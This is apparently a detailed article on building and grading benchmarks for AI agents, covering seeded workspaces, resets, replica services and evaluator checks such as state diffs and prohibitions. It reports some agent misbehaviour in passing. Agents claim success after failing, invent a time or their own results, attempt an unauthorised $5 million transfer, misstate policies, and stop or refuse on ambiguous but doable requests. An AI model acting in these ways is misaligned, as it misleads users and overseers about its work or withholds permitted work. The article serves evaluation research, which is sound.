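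Sharing a seed between tasks saves work but makes the seed harder to edit. Several WorkBench tasks depend on the user's first free slot. If an author added a morning meeting to make one task harder, the right answer to another could move by an hour. WorkBench computes its expected results from the databases, so its author could update them by rerunning the functions, while an author who had typed the answers in by hand would have to check them all.

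Language models can write the seed together with the rest of the task. For some of Agent-Diff's tasks, Pysklo and colleagues gave a model a prepared seed and asked it to write the request and the checks, while for others the model wrote all three. One human-written seed, for Box, has two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one of them in the wrong folder. The agent must delete the misfiled copy and tag the other if it mentions Argentina.

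STAGE-Claw (Liang et al.) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write each task and the instructions for building its environment. A second model checks the result and returns faulty tasks for repair. An accepted task needed 2.67 rounds of repair on average, cost $35 to $40, and took one to two hours. People then reviewed every task, so the full cost was somewhat higher.

A language model can write records that are consistent but still unconvincing. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a language model as one source of task ideas for *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer. The model produced many ideas quickly, but they often included unrealistic files and workflows that combined unrelated operations. About 90% of the final tasks came from trained annotators, who used real documents where possible and made sure that names, dates, amounts and message histories agreed across applications.

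Chen and colleagues' generator produces a whole organisation from a short description of a company, including its size, its software and the period to simulate. A language model expands the description into a company profile, and the generator creates employees, roles, accounts and projects, each with dates. It then adds events, such as experiments, payments, reports and conversations, to a graph that other software can query for the facts on any given day. Finally, it turns the graph into mailboxes, chats, calendars and files, and a language model writes the documents.

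The expected outcomes come from the same graph. In one example, three machine-learning training runs finish, and the user must recommend one of them. Run B has the lowest error, but the laboratory's rule is to compare only runs that used the same data, and Run B used more data. Code applies the rule to the records and gets Run A. The agent can read the results and the rule, but not this answer.

With this method, nobody can update a record and forget to update the answer, as long as the code recalculates both. The generator also rejects a build if a task refers to a document that does not match an exact revision and the data behind it. However, as with WorkBench's functions, one mistake in the code can make several expected outcomes wrong even though the records look consistent.

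The generator also can't guarantee that a situation makes sense to a reader. On one simulated day, a colleague sends the user two requests. One is to send every unsent invoice of at least 1,500, whatever its due date, and the other is to send unsent invoices that are overdue. The generator treats these as separate tasks, but GPT-6 Luna read them as conflicting rules, asked which one applied and sent nothing, so it failed both tasks.

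Agents stopped to ask, or reported that they were blocked, in 28.9% of attempts at business-system tasks. The benchmark's answer is defensible, since an agent could carry out both invoice requests. But many human assistants would probably have asked too, and an author who had written the two messages by hand might have noticed that one looked like a correction of the other.

The evaluation organisation covers six months and provides 120 tasks for 44 employees. Computing the answer from the records works at any scale, although building a generator for one design review would waste effort. For that review, a few lines of code can read the two seeded calendars, apply the policy and confirm that the first shared hour is 11:00, which would catch the time-zone mistake before any agent runs.

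### Resetting between runs

After one run, the design review is already on Thursday and the Atlas folder contains an agenda, so the software has to restore the seeded state before the next run. Discarding the used environment and building a new one is safer than undoing the agent's changes, because a cleanup program may miss some of them.

Agent-Diff does this with a feature of the PostgreSQL database, which can hold many separate sets of tables, called schemas, side by side. A run goes through these steps:

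1. The software creates a new schema with its own name.
2. It fills the tables from the task's template.
3. It saves a copy of every table.
4. The agent writes code, which runs in a container, an isolated software environment. When the code contacts Slack or Google Calendar, the container redirects the traffic to a local replica that reads and writes only this run's schema.
5. When the agent stops, the software copies the tables again, and the evaluator uses the two copies to find what changed.

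Each run gets its own schema, so changes left by the last agent don't affect it. Separate schemas also let many runs go on at once. This was valuable to Pysklo and colleagues, who ran each of nine models 2,016 times, for more than 18,000 runs in all. If two agents shared one calendar, the first to move the design review would spoil the task for the second, and its change would also appear among the second agent's changes.

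Yuan and colleagues solve the same problem for websites. Each of their simulated sites stores its state in a structured text file tied to a browser cookie, a small identifier that the browser sends with each request. Two agents can therefore use the same site at once and see different inboxes. A reset can remove an agent's uploaded files along with the rest of its state.

Data can also leak between runs through files or memory outside the application's database. Pysklo and colleagues clear the agent's scratch files between tests because a note from an earlier run might contain an identifier or even the answer. Liang and colleagues start a new copy of the agent for every run because the software they test can retain information from earlier work.

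Chen and colleagues deliberately isolate tasks less. If an employee has several tasks on one day, the agent does them one after another in the same workspace, as a real assistant would. This causes a grading problem when two tasks concern the same account. If the first changes records that the second depends on, the second's expected outcome may no longer follow from what the agent sees.

They exclude a business-system task when this has happened and the agent attempted the task but didn't pass. This removed between zero and seven tasks from each run. The numbers are small, but models are no longer graded on exactly the same tasks, and because a pass still counts, the exclusions can only raise a score. Giving each task a fresh copy of the workspace would avoid this, but would lose the continuity they wanted.

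A reset may not always produce the same state. Before accepting a task, Liang and colleagues' checking model builds the environment twice from a clean start and compares the files, calendars, reminders, notes and emails. This should reveal random identifiers or records that sometimes fail to load. It may miss a seed that calculates "tomorrow" from the real date, because two builds on the same day would match. A task author can catch that error by building the environment again with the computer's clock set to another day.

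### Mock services, replicas and live services

The seeded state needs software that responds to the agent's calls. The simplest choice is a mock service, which imitates only what its author thinks the tasks need. In WorkBench, for example, the tools are 26 functions that read and change five databases. Styles and colleagues avoided real services such as Gmail because they require a login and change over time.

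Mocks are easy enough to build that they can cover many applications. Shepard and Salimans offer about 500 operations across their 47 mock applications. The operations copy the form of the real interfaces, including required fields, common errors and paginated results, but leave out logging in. Whether a mock is good enough depends on the task. If the mock calendar creates a new event whenever an agent edits one, an agent that follows the design review's policy will appear to have broken that policy.

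A replica aims to behave like the real service. Pysklo and colleagues define this aim precisely. They describe a service as a function $f$ that takes a request and the current state $S$, and returns a new state $S'$ and an output $O$:

$$f:(\mathcal{R},S)\to(S',O)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible requests. If $\hat f$ is the replica, the two are behaviourally equivalent over a smaller set of requests $\mathcal{R}^*$ when

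$$\forall r\in\mathcal{R}^*,\,S:\quad f(r,S)=\hat f(r,S)$$

The replica and the original service must return the same output and end in the same state for every request in the smaller set, from every starting state. If an agent moves an existing meeting to 11:00, both must confirm the change and store it. If the agent tries to move a meeting that no longer exists, both must return the same error and change nothing. The replica's internal code can be completely different.

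The set $\mathcal{R}^*$ contains only the requests that the benchmark's tasks use, because copying every operation of Google Calendar would take a huge amount of work and benefit few tasks. Pysklo and colleagues cover 108 operations across their four services. They build the replicas from public documentation and test them against the real services, including on unusual requests. This approach still has two limits. The real services hide their internal state, so testers can compare it only through what later requests return, and agents also send requests that an author did not expect.

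The second limit matters most when agents explore. In Agent-Diff's main comparison, the agents receive no documentation and have to find the operations by trial and error, although they may know some from training. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 tries to organise files in Box with the wrong set of operations, gets empty responses, and reports success anyway. If the real Box would have returned a clear error, the replica made the task harder than it should be. A task author can look for such cases by logging every agent request and testing the unexpected ones against the real service.

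Using real applications, as STAGE-Claw does, removes the need to build imitations. It also exposes agents to permission problems and other faults that a file-based imitation would leave out. However, testing is slower. Liang and colleagues ran the tasks one at a time to keep them from interfering with each other. At the average times they report, one attempt at all 40 tasks by each of the 11 models takes about 65 hours in total.

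For two of their five tool sets, Wu and colleagues connect agents to the live Notion and GitHub services through the companies' official interfaces. They argue that simulated environments can't reproduce some of the complexity of real work, such as the automatic tests that GitHub runs when someone changes a repository. This argument is strong for a task about those tests but weaker for the design review, which needs only ordinary searches and edits.

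Live services can change without warning. The original OSWorld benchmark, published in 2024, included browser tasks on public websites. A 2025 audit found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. The 13 tasks are 28% of the 46, so one would expect a drop of that size on the Chrome tasks if the agent could otherwise have completed all 13. A reader who compared that score with one from before the changes would conclude that the newer agent was much worse.

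For OSWorld 2.0, Yuan and colleagues built their own versions of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. They renamed most of the sites, partly because an agent that closed a tab might otherwise open the real Gmail by mistake. Agents can still search the open web, so some outside variation remains.

Each release also fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, testing code and operating-system images. Corrections go into a new release, and the old one stays unchanged. Scores are comparable only within a release. This rule would help any benchmark, since even a small correction to a seed can change which agents pass.

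For the design review, a mock or replica of the four tools is enough. It must support searching and editing events, reading another person's busy times, sending email, updating cards and copying files. It should also keep an event's identifier and guests' replies when an agent edits the event.

### Messages that arrive during a run

In a real office, the facts can change while someone is working. Ten of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks test this by sending the agent new emails or chat messages during the run. In one, the agent fills in purchase orders according to a manager's rules. While it works, the manager allows an exception for a camera. Later she raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules once and never checks the chat again will submit a form based on outdated rules.

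These tasks still begin from a fixed state, but two runs may differ in what has happened by the time a message arrives. If a timer triggers the message, a slow agent receives it earlier in its work than a fast one, and the same agent may receive it at a different point when the model provider's servers are busy.

Timing a message by the agent's step count removes the effect of server speed, but the same step can fall at different points in a run. With Yuan and colleagues' settings, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps per task when it could combine several actions in one step, and about 190 when it could not. A message at step 50 would arrive halfway through an average run in the first case but only about a quarter of the way through in the second, when the agent would have less work to correct.

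An author can instead tie the message to something the agent does, such as opening the order form. The message then arrives at the same stage of the work regardless of the agent's speed. But some agents may never take that action, for example because they edit the form with a script, so the author needs a second trigger to ensure the message arrives before the run ends.

Suppose Priya Shah writes during the design review task to say that she can no longer meet at 11:00. The software could deliver her message just after the agent first reads her calendar, and at the same moment mark her as busy from 11:00 to 12:00. The first shared hour would then start at 12:00. An agent that had already moved the meeting and sent the email would have to move the meeting again and send a second email, so the contract would have to allow two emails and require the last one to give the right time.

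The author would also need to recheck the distractors. An agent that confused the two Priyas would now choose the right hour, because Priya Nair is also free from 12:00. The author could extend Nair's busy period to 13:00 so that this mistake again leads to a different time.

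## Judging the agent's actions or the results

Once the calendars, cards and files are in place, the author has to decide which evidence the evaluator will read. A finished run of the design review task leaves three kinds. The trajectory lists the calls that the agent made, such as a search of Priya Shah's calendar. The final state shows where the review ended up and what the Atlas folder contains. The agent's messages tell the user what it did. (The email to Priya belongs to the final state, because the simulated mail service stores it as a record.)

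Checking only an agent's actions or only its results can miss a failure. An agent can make every necessary call and then an extra one that makes the results wrong, or it can leave the right records after breaking a rule along the way.

### The argument for checking only the results

WorkBench's evaluator compares the databases at the end of a run with the expected ones and ignores the calls that produced them. The case for this approach has three premises:

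1. A task can usually be completed in several ways, and its author cannot list them all.
2. Agents make mistakes and recover from them, and a corrected mistake does no harm.
3. The user cares about the result, not about how the agent reached it.

If all three are true, checks on the path can only add false failures, where the agent did the task correctly but is marked as failing.

Styles and colleagues illustrate the first two with a request to create a task for Sam on the "Front end" board. The agent enters the name as "Front End". The tool returns an error that gives the correct name, and the agent repeats the call with that name. Sam's task is now on the right board, and the rejected call changed nothing. An evaluator that expected exactly one call would fail this run.

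Agents can often solve a task correctly in more than one way. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of work with geographic data, points out that correct runs can differ in the order of independent steps and in their choice of interchangeable operations. In its tests, agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks, so scoring them on how closely they followed a correct path would have greatly overstated how well they did.

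*AgentLens* (2026) makes path comparison more flexible for coding agents. It merges at least two successful runs of a task into a branching record of known solutions and compares new runs with that record. This allows more than one strategy, but a correct strategy that no earlier agent used may still look wrong.

These difficulties are stronger objections to prescribing a whole path than to imposing a single requirement, such as checking a customer's identity before issuing a refund, which leaves the agent free to do everything else in any order. Anthropic's example of a refund contract requires a call to verify identity and also checks that the refund went through.

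### Where the path matters

An agent in τ-bench that processes a return without the customer's required confirmation still passes, even though the customer has lost the chance to stop the return. It therefore seems doubtful that users care only about results.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, high stakes alone did not make participants demand confirmation. Their demands corresponded more closely to whether an action was irreversible and visible to other people. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study could not establish which property mattered.

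*AgentAbstain* (2026) criticises Gemini 3 Flash for carrying out a mass deletion, as instructed, without first asking the user to confirm. Asking first is a reasonable standard for a cautious assistant, but a contract can fairly require confirmation before an irreversible action only if the request or the policy mentions it.

Suppose the office policy lets the agent see when Priya Shah is busy but not read the notes on her private appointments. If the agent reads the notes anyway, an evaluator that looks only at the final state cannot detect it, because reading a note changes no records. Checking only results is therefore enough only if the final state records everything that matters. *GroundEval* checks access rules against the agent's observable calls, not the model's explanation of its own reasoning, which may not be faithful.

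A failed attempt can also leave the records unchanged. In another AgentAbstain case, an agent tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the account held too little money. The failed transfer did no harm, but the agent's decision was as bad as if the money had been there.

The premise that corrected mistakes do no harm is true of the misspelled board name, because the tool rejected the first call, but it is less safe when a call succeeds and the agent later reverses it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly. There must be a complete record of that state, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outside party may have seen or acted on the change. Suppose the agent moving the design review cancels someone else's Thursday meeting, finds a better slot and puts the meeting back.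 If the guests have already received a cancellation notice, the agent has not undone the cancellation, even if the calendar looks the same as before.

Undoing an action can also destroy someone else's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, the agent created a table and another writer then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action erased the row too, but a comparison of the database's initial and final states would find no change.

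*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classifies sending an email as irreversible because the software running the agent cannot undo it by itself. If the agent tells Priya that the review is at 10:00 and then sends a correction, she has received both messages. A final-state check will find both if the simulated mail service keeps every delivered message, but may miss the first if it reads only the Sent folder and the agent has deleted the message from there.

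Some simulations do not record an action's outside effects. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), one tool sends a password-reset link. The call affects the security of a customer's account but does not change the benchmark's database, so the evaluator checks both the calls and the final state. A task author who prefers to check only the state can have the simulated service record each delivery in a log that the agent cannot edit.

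### Right by luck

An agent can also reach the right result without checking that it is right. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent refunds the correct charge for the correct amount, but never checks that it was a duplicate. If another customer's charge were not a duplicate, the same behaviour could give away money.

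Their benchmark, SafeActBench, specifies the evidence that each action requires. Let $\mathcal{R}(a)$ be the set of facts that action $a$ requires, and $E_a$ the set of facts that the agent has established before taking it. The action is supported if the first set lies wholly within the second:

$$\mathcal{R}(a)\subseteq E_a$$

The refund requires, among other things, that the charge be a duplicate and be eligible. The agent must have learned these facts about that specific charge, and looking up another charge for the same amount does not count. It may collect the evidence in any order, and actions that do not depend on one another may also come in any order.

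In the 131 tasks that call for a single action, ten combinations of model and harness succeeded in 31% to 61% of attempts. When they only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, they were right 78% to 98% of the time. The two sets contain different cases, so part of this gap may come from differences in difficulty. But Lin and colleagues found that agents often acted too early or stopped investigating too soon, and usually carried out a single action correctly once they had the evidence.

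A well-designed seed can expose many lucky guesses without the evaluator checking the agent's path, as the calendars in the design review do. A refund task could include a second charge that looks like a duplicate but isn't. The evaluator needs to check the path when the task author cannot make a shortcut produce a different result.

Errors that an agent corrects without harm can still be useful to measure. In *Prefix Executability*, Amir H. (2026) tests whether each call could run given the state and data at that point, and reports recovery from failed calls separately. Agents that followed an unverified plan often had higher final success rates than agents without one, but considerably fewer of their runs were executable at every step. A developer would want to know this because repeated errors waste time and money, but such errors are a poor reason to fail a run that did what the user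 asked.

### Goal states in τ-bench

In τ-bench, the task's author lists the write actions that solve the task, meaning those that change the database. These actions define a goal state. The evaluator compares the final database with this goal state rather than comparing the agent's calls with the list, so an agent can look up orders and prices in any sequence. Yao and colleagues define the score for a run as

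$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information and 0 otherwise. For Mei Davis's return, the evaluator searches the messages only for the two savings, so it would accept them even if the agent had matched them with the wrong options. τ-bench also supports separate checks on actions and communication, but most tasks leave them out of the main score, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026).

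Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated how much this method misses. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks and had GPT-5 check the full conversations and tool calls for problems. A success counted only if the agent also followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, had done what it said it had done, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions.

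Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the successes broke at least one condition. The stricter standard also changed the ranking. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 originally beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61%, but under the six conditions it scored 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 27%.

The judge's findings look fairly reliable. The researchers read all 131 of the airline successes that it had flagged, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. Actions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of each model's violations in the airline tasks, and false statements about policies, prices or flights were also common. The results therefore support checking what agents say as much as checking the steps they take. The standard is severe, since one minor misstatement cancels a success just as an unauthorised refund does.

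### Milestones and minefields in ToolSandbox

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Apple, checks events during the run as well as the result. It has 1,032 test scenarios, with events that must occur marked as milestones and events that must not occur marked as minefields.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

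1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right details.
3. The agent calls the tool that sends messages, with the right details.
4. The message database contains the right phone number and approximately the right text.

The first two milestones can happen in either order, but both must precede the third, and the fourth comes last. An agent may try to send the message too early, get an error, switch the service on and try again. The failed attempt doesn't matter, because the evaluator searches the whole run for the best match to the milestones in a permitted order.

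Each match receives a similarity between 0 and 1, and the evaluator averages them. If $M^+$ stands for the milestones and $M^-$ for the minefields, the final score is

$$\text{score}=\text{score}_{M^+}\times\mathbb{I}(\text{score}_{M^-}=0)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a run that hits a minefield scores zero. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. GPT-4 invents a time and passes it to the tool that calculates the difference between two times. That call is a minefield because the agent could only guess the current time, so the run scores zero.

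Milestones allow much more variation than a fixed list of calls, but they can still be too strict if the task author includes a step that is convenient but unnecessary. For example, if the user in the text-message scenario had already given the phone number, requiring a search of the contacts would penalise an agent that rightly skipped it.

### Six families of checks in CRM-Agent-Bench

CRM-Agent-Bench, which Salesforce published in October 2026, combines all three kinds of evidence. It contains 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including payments, travel and customer support. Each run starts from a fresh set of records, and a simulated user responds to the agent for up to 30 turns. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, divide the checks into six families:

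| Family | Condition for passing | Tasks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected actions | The required calls succeed, as many times as the task requires | 529 |
| Arguments | The calls contain the right values | 493 |
| Order | The named calls happen in the required order | 164 |
| Reply | The agent tells the user the required information | 402 |
| Target state | Particular records have the right final values | 180 |
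| Prohibitions | The agent makes no forbidden call, uses no forbidden argument and leaves protected records unchanged | 165 |

A model judges the replies, and programs do the other checks. Each contract declares only the checks that its author considers relevant. As in ThinkingBox, the verdict is the product of the declared checks, so a run succeeds only if it passes them all.

The agent therefore fails if it misses a required transaction, even if its reply is good, or if it makes a forbidden call, even if the final state is correct. An expected action counts only if the call succeeds, but a prohibited call fails the task even if the tool rejects it, so the evaluator would catch the attempted $5 million transfer.

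One task shows how an agent can recover and pass. The user asks to transfer $1,000 from an account that holds $180, then changes the amount to $50. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview validates the first transfer, the check fails for insufficient funds, and the agent tells the user. It then validates and executes the smaller transfer.

The contract requires two validation calls. An agent that saw the $180 balance and immediately explained the problem would make only one and fail, even if it transferred the $50 correctly. The requirement seems too strict unless the bank's policy says that every request needs validation.

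In another task, the user asks for a $15.50 PayPal checkout. The agent must process the payment, send a receipt, award 155 loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does all this and correctly reports the points. The user then asks for timestamps and other identifiers that the tools did not return. The agent wrongly says it invented its earlier result, and later runs the whole checkout again.

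The checks on actions, arguments, order and reply all pass. Only the state check fails, because the account has 310 points instead of 155. The model judge should also have flagged the agent's self-contradiction but did not. An evaluator that read only the final records would have caught the error, which supports using state checks. However, only 200 of the benchmark's 555 tasks check any part of the final state. If this task had been one of the other 355, the evaluator would have missed the second payment.

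Success on the full contracts ranged from 64.3% to 83.6% across the sixteen systems tested. For four of them, Banerjee and colleagues also calculated scores using only the checks on replies. These scores were 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points too high, or about 60 tasks. Adding the check for expected actions removed 45 to 50 of the apparent successes.

Those figures show that checking replies is not enough, but not that an evaluator needs to check the agent's path. The calculation added the action check before the state check, so checking the final records might have caught some of the same failures. Another 153 tasks have no requirement for the reply, so they passed the reply-only stage automatically.

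The results on the 165 tasks with prohibitions show why a contract must also require useful work. In 2,640 attempts at these tasks, the sixteen systems avoided all forbidden behaviour 91.2% of the time but satisfied the whole contract only 66.8% of the time. On the tasks without prohibitions, they succeeded 82.1% of the time.

In 644 attempts, the agent broke no prohibition but failed another requirement. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions, at 95.2%, but ranked fourteenth overall. It also made the fewest tool calls per task, so its good record may partly reflect how little it did.

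### When to constrain the path

An evaluator contract should constrain the agent's actions when two runs could produce the same final state and messages, but only one follows a rule that the agent was given or could find. The constraint should require an event, forbid one, or set the order of two, and leave everything else free. Before adding it, the task designer should check whether a different initial state or a delivery log would make the difference visible in the final state.

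A task author must also decide whether a failed attempt breaks a prohibition. Trying to send money without permission should normally count, since the agent has already made the wrong decision, but a misspelled name that causes a harmless error should not.

The design review task needs few constraints on the agent's actions. The contract doesn't have to require a search of Priya Shah's calendar, because with this seeded state an agent that skips the search will choose the wrong hour. Looking at Priya Nair's calendar is unnecessary but breaks no rule. A delivery log records every email the agent sent, including any it later deleted. The only path constraint worth adding is a ban on cancelling or moving anyone else's meeting, even if the agent puts it back before the run ends. The office policy should also state this ban so that the agent can know about it.

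## Writing checks on the final state

Apart from that ban, the evaluator can judge the design review from the records left at the end of the run. If it checks only the meeting, the email, the card and the copied agenda, an agent that got all four right would pass even if it had also deleted the full agenda. The author could add a check that the full agenda still exists, another that the August card hasn't changed, and so on for every record in the workplace.

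It is easier to find everything that changed during the run and reject any change the task did not call for. Agent-Diff (Pysklo et al.) does this and gives a formula for each step.

### The state diff

Agent-Diff copies every table before and after a run. Call the two copies of a table $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$. Each row $r$ has a primary key, written $\text{key}(r)$, which is an identifier that no other row in the table shares. There are three sets of changes:

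$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = T_{\text{after}} \setminus T_{\text{before}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{del}} = T_{\text{before}} \setminus T_{\text{after}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{mod}} = \{(r,r') : r \in T_{\text{before}},\ r' \in T_{\text{after}},\ \text{key}(r) = \text{key}(r'),\ r \neq r'\}$$

The backslash means "without", so the first set contains rows that exist only in the later copy, and the second contains rows that exist only in the earlier copy. The third set pairs the old and new versions of each row that kept its key but changed in some other way. The three sets make up the state diff, $\Delta S$.

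Taken literally, the formulas would count an edited row as an addition, a deletion and an update, because its new version is missing from the earlier copy and its old version is missing from the later one. The software has to match rows by key first, so that moving the design review counts only as an update.

A correct run of the design review produces four changes that matter, however many searches or failed calls the agent makes. The diff leaves out anything the agent did and then undid, such as creating a file and deleting it.

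It also leaves out anything the copies do not contain. The scoring in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares access permissions and settings, as well as the data, before and after each trial. The design review needs this too, because an agent that made the Atlas folder public would change a permission, and a comparison of the files alone would miss it.

A diff also can't show a value that a tool never saved. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares the tools in four benchmarks with their documentation. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that may receive untrustworthy tool results, the tool for reserving a rental car repeats the end time in its success message but doesn't store it. If one agent books the car until Friday and another until Sunday, the records show no difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that Agent-Diff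 also takes its replica services as given. Before writing a check on a field, an author should therefore call the tool and confirm that the field changes.

### Assertions

The task author describes each expected change in an assertion. The one for the design review's card has four parts:

1. **Type of change:** updated.
2. **Table:** cards.
3. **Field conditions:** the identifier is that of the open card, and the due date changes from 16 to 17 September.
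4. **Expected count:** one.

The evaluator searches the diff for updated cards that meet the conditions and counts them. The assertion holds if it finds exactly one.

Conditions can be looser than an exact match. *Evaluation DSL*, the documentation for Agent-Diff's assertion language, lists tests for whether a value is larger than another, belongs to a list, contains certain text, matches a pattern or exists. A check can also use a minimum or maximum count instead of an exact one. For an updated record, it can specify a field's old value, its new value or both.

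All the conditions in an assertion must hold at once. An author can allow one field to have any of several values, but the documentation describes no way to accept either of two whole sets of changes. This is a problem when a task has more than one correct outcome.

### Ignored fields and the closed-world rule

Some values change in every correct run but don't matter, such as when someone last saved a card. The task author lists these as ignored fields. In Agent-Diff, people review each task's ignored fields and assertions to make sure the checks leave out incidental changes but cover every meaningful one.

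The closed-world rule then requires an explanation for everything in the diff. For a task $\tau$, let $A(\tau)$ be its assertions and $F(\tau)$ its ignored fields. The function $\text{cover}$ returns the changes that match an assertion or involve only ignored fields. A run is clean if nothing remains once the evaluator has removed those changes from the diff:

$$\text{clean}(\tau)=\mathbb{1}\left[\Delta S(\tau)\setminus\text{cover}(A(\tau),F(\tau))=\varnothing\right]$$

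The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ gives 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. To pass, a run must be clean and satisfy every assertion:

$$\text{Pass}(\tau)=\text{clean}(\tau)\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[\bigwedge_{a\in A(\tau)}\text{sat}(a,\Delta S)=1\right]$$

Here $\text{sat}(a,\Delta S)$ is 1 if assertion $a$ holds, and the large wedge means "and" across all the assertions.

Suppose an agent makes the design review's four changes and also gives the August card a new due date. The assertions all hold, but they cover only four of the five changes, so the run isn't clean, and it fails. If another agent makes only three of the changes, leaving out the email, its run is clean but the email assertion fails. A run in which the agent does nothing is also clean, so the rule can't replace the assertions.

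The rule also covers single fields. If the agent moves the meeting and changes its title, the new title must be explained too. Pysklo and colleagues' rule also covers unexpected new and deleted records, but the documentation describes the language's strict setting only as a check for extra field changes. Anyone who uses the software should test the setting on all three kinds of change before relying on it.

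Ignoring a field can let through more than the author intended. If a check ignores file names because agents may name the copied agenda differently, an agent could rename every other file in the workplace and still pass. It is safer to leave the name out of the conditions for the new file. The assertion then explains the whole new record, whatever its name, and renaming an existing file still counts as an unexplained change.

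The closed-world rule suits older software as well as online services. *LegacyWorld* (2026) tests agents on desktop programs, including one for dental patients' records. For tasks in that program, the evaluator compares the database before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields. The benchmark allows no unexpected changes to the files, rows and application state it monitors, so damage elsewhere would go undetected.

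### Three designs compared

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, borrows two terms from program specification. A task's postcondition is that the requested records exist with the requested values, and its frame condition limits what else may change. Benchmarks differ mainly in how they check the frame condition.

STAGE-Claw (Liang et al.) defines success as reaching any of a set of acceptable final states. Every final-state check defines such a set, even if its author never writes it out. The set should include every correct result and exclude every wrong one.

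**Matching one complete goal state.** This design accepts only one final state. Yao and colleagues use it in τ-bench, as do Styles and colleagues in WorkBench. Any missing, wrong or extra change makes the final database differ from the goal, so the comparison checks the frame condition automatically. Yao and colleagues require the final database to be identical to the goal, so Pysklo and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they write that τ-bench doesn't check for changes to unrelated records.

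The main risk is a false failure, in which the evaluator rejects a correct run. If a task has two correct results, the evaluator rejects one of them, and it may also reject a run only because a timestamp differs. Both benchmarks therefore include only tasks with a unique outcome.

A complete comparison can also show how a run failed. Styles and colleagues record a side effect when an agent changes the databases in a way that doesn't match the goal. In their 2024 tests, GPT-4 completed 39% of the website analytics tasks and the same share of the project management tasks, but it caused side effects in 54% of the analytics tasks and only 4% of the project management tasks. So most of its failed analytics runs made incorrect changes to the databases, while most of its failed project management runs changed nothing. Accuracy alone would hide this difference, which would matter to anyone whose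 records the agent was editing.

**Checking only the required changes.** In Microsoft's quiet-room example, two of the checks require the ticket to be marked as solved, with the resolution "modification-completed". An agent that also closed every other ticket would still pass these two checks alone. In the full ThinkingBox tasks, Li and colleagues specify forbidden collateral changes as well as expected ones.

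This design is easy to write and tolerates many correct results. However, it also accepts far too many wrong ones, because it allows any damage to records that the author didn't mention. Authors can add checks against particular mistakes. For example, Shepard and Salimans use negative assertions in AutomationBench to stop an agent from passing by emailing everyone in the company instead of the intended person. They also strengthened the scoring after training runs on the benchmark exposed some tricks for earning undeserved credit. But a negative assertion catches only a mistake that someone has thought of or seen.

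A check can combine assertions about the required changes with a closed-world rule that rejects any change the author didn't anticipate. The assertions can allow some variation, such as any wording for an email. A correct run can still fail if the author forgets to allow a harmless change it makes, and an incorrect run can pass if an assertion is too loose. Authors are more likely to notice the false failures, because a known correct run will fail and the diff will show the unexplained change.

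The designs give different verdicts on the same runs of the design review:

| Run | One goal state | Required changes only | Required changes and closed-world rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four changes are right | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent forgets the email | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The agent also edits the August card | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The email is correct but its wording differs from the goal | Fail | Pass | Pass |
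| The agent sends Priya Shah the same email twice | Fail | Pass, unless the check counts emails | Fail, if the assertion allows only one |
| The agent cancels a colleague's meeting and restores it exactly | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last run always passes the check on the final state because its final records are correct, so it can fail only under the separate ban on moving other people's meetings.

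The closed-world rule doesn't catch the duplicate email, because an assertion explains every change that meets its conditions, including the second email. The run fails only because the number of emails doesn't match the expected count. If the author had asked for at least one email, the check would have passed no matter how many matching emails the agent sent Priya.

### AppWorld's tests for collateral damage

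AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark by Harsh Trivedi and colleagues, used an earlier form of the closed-world check. Its agents operate simulated everyday apps, and its tests check for collateral damage as well as the requested changes.

Abrich describes the tests for one task, in which the agent must send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The reference solution, a known sequence of actions that completes the task, sends three requests. The tests check the agent's answer, which tables changed, and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing requests. They then use the receiver of each new request to match it to an expected share. The agent can send the requests in any order, but it fails if it changes a table unrelated to the task.

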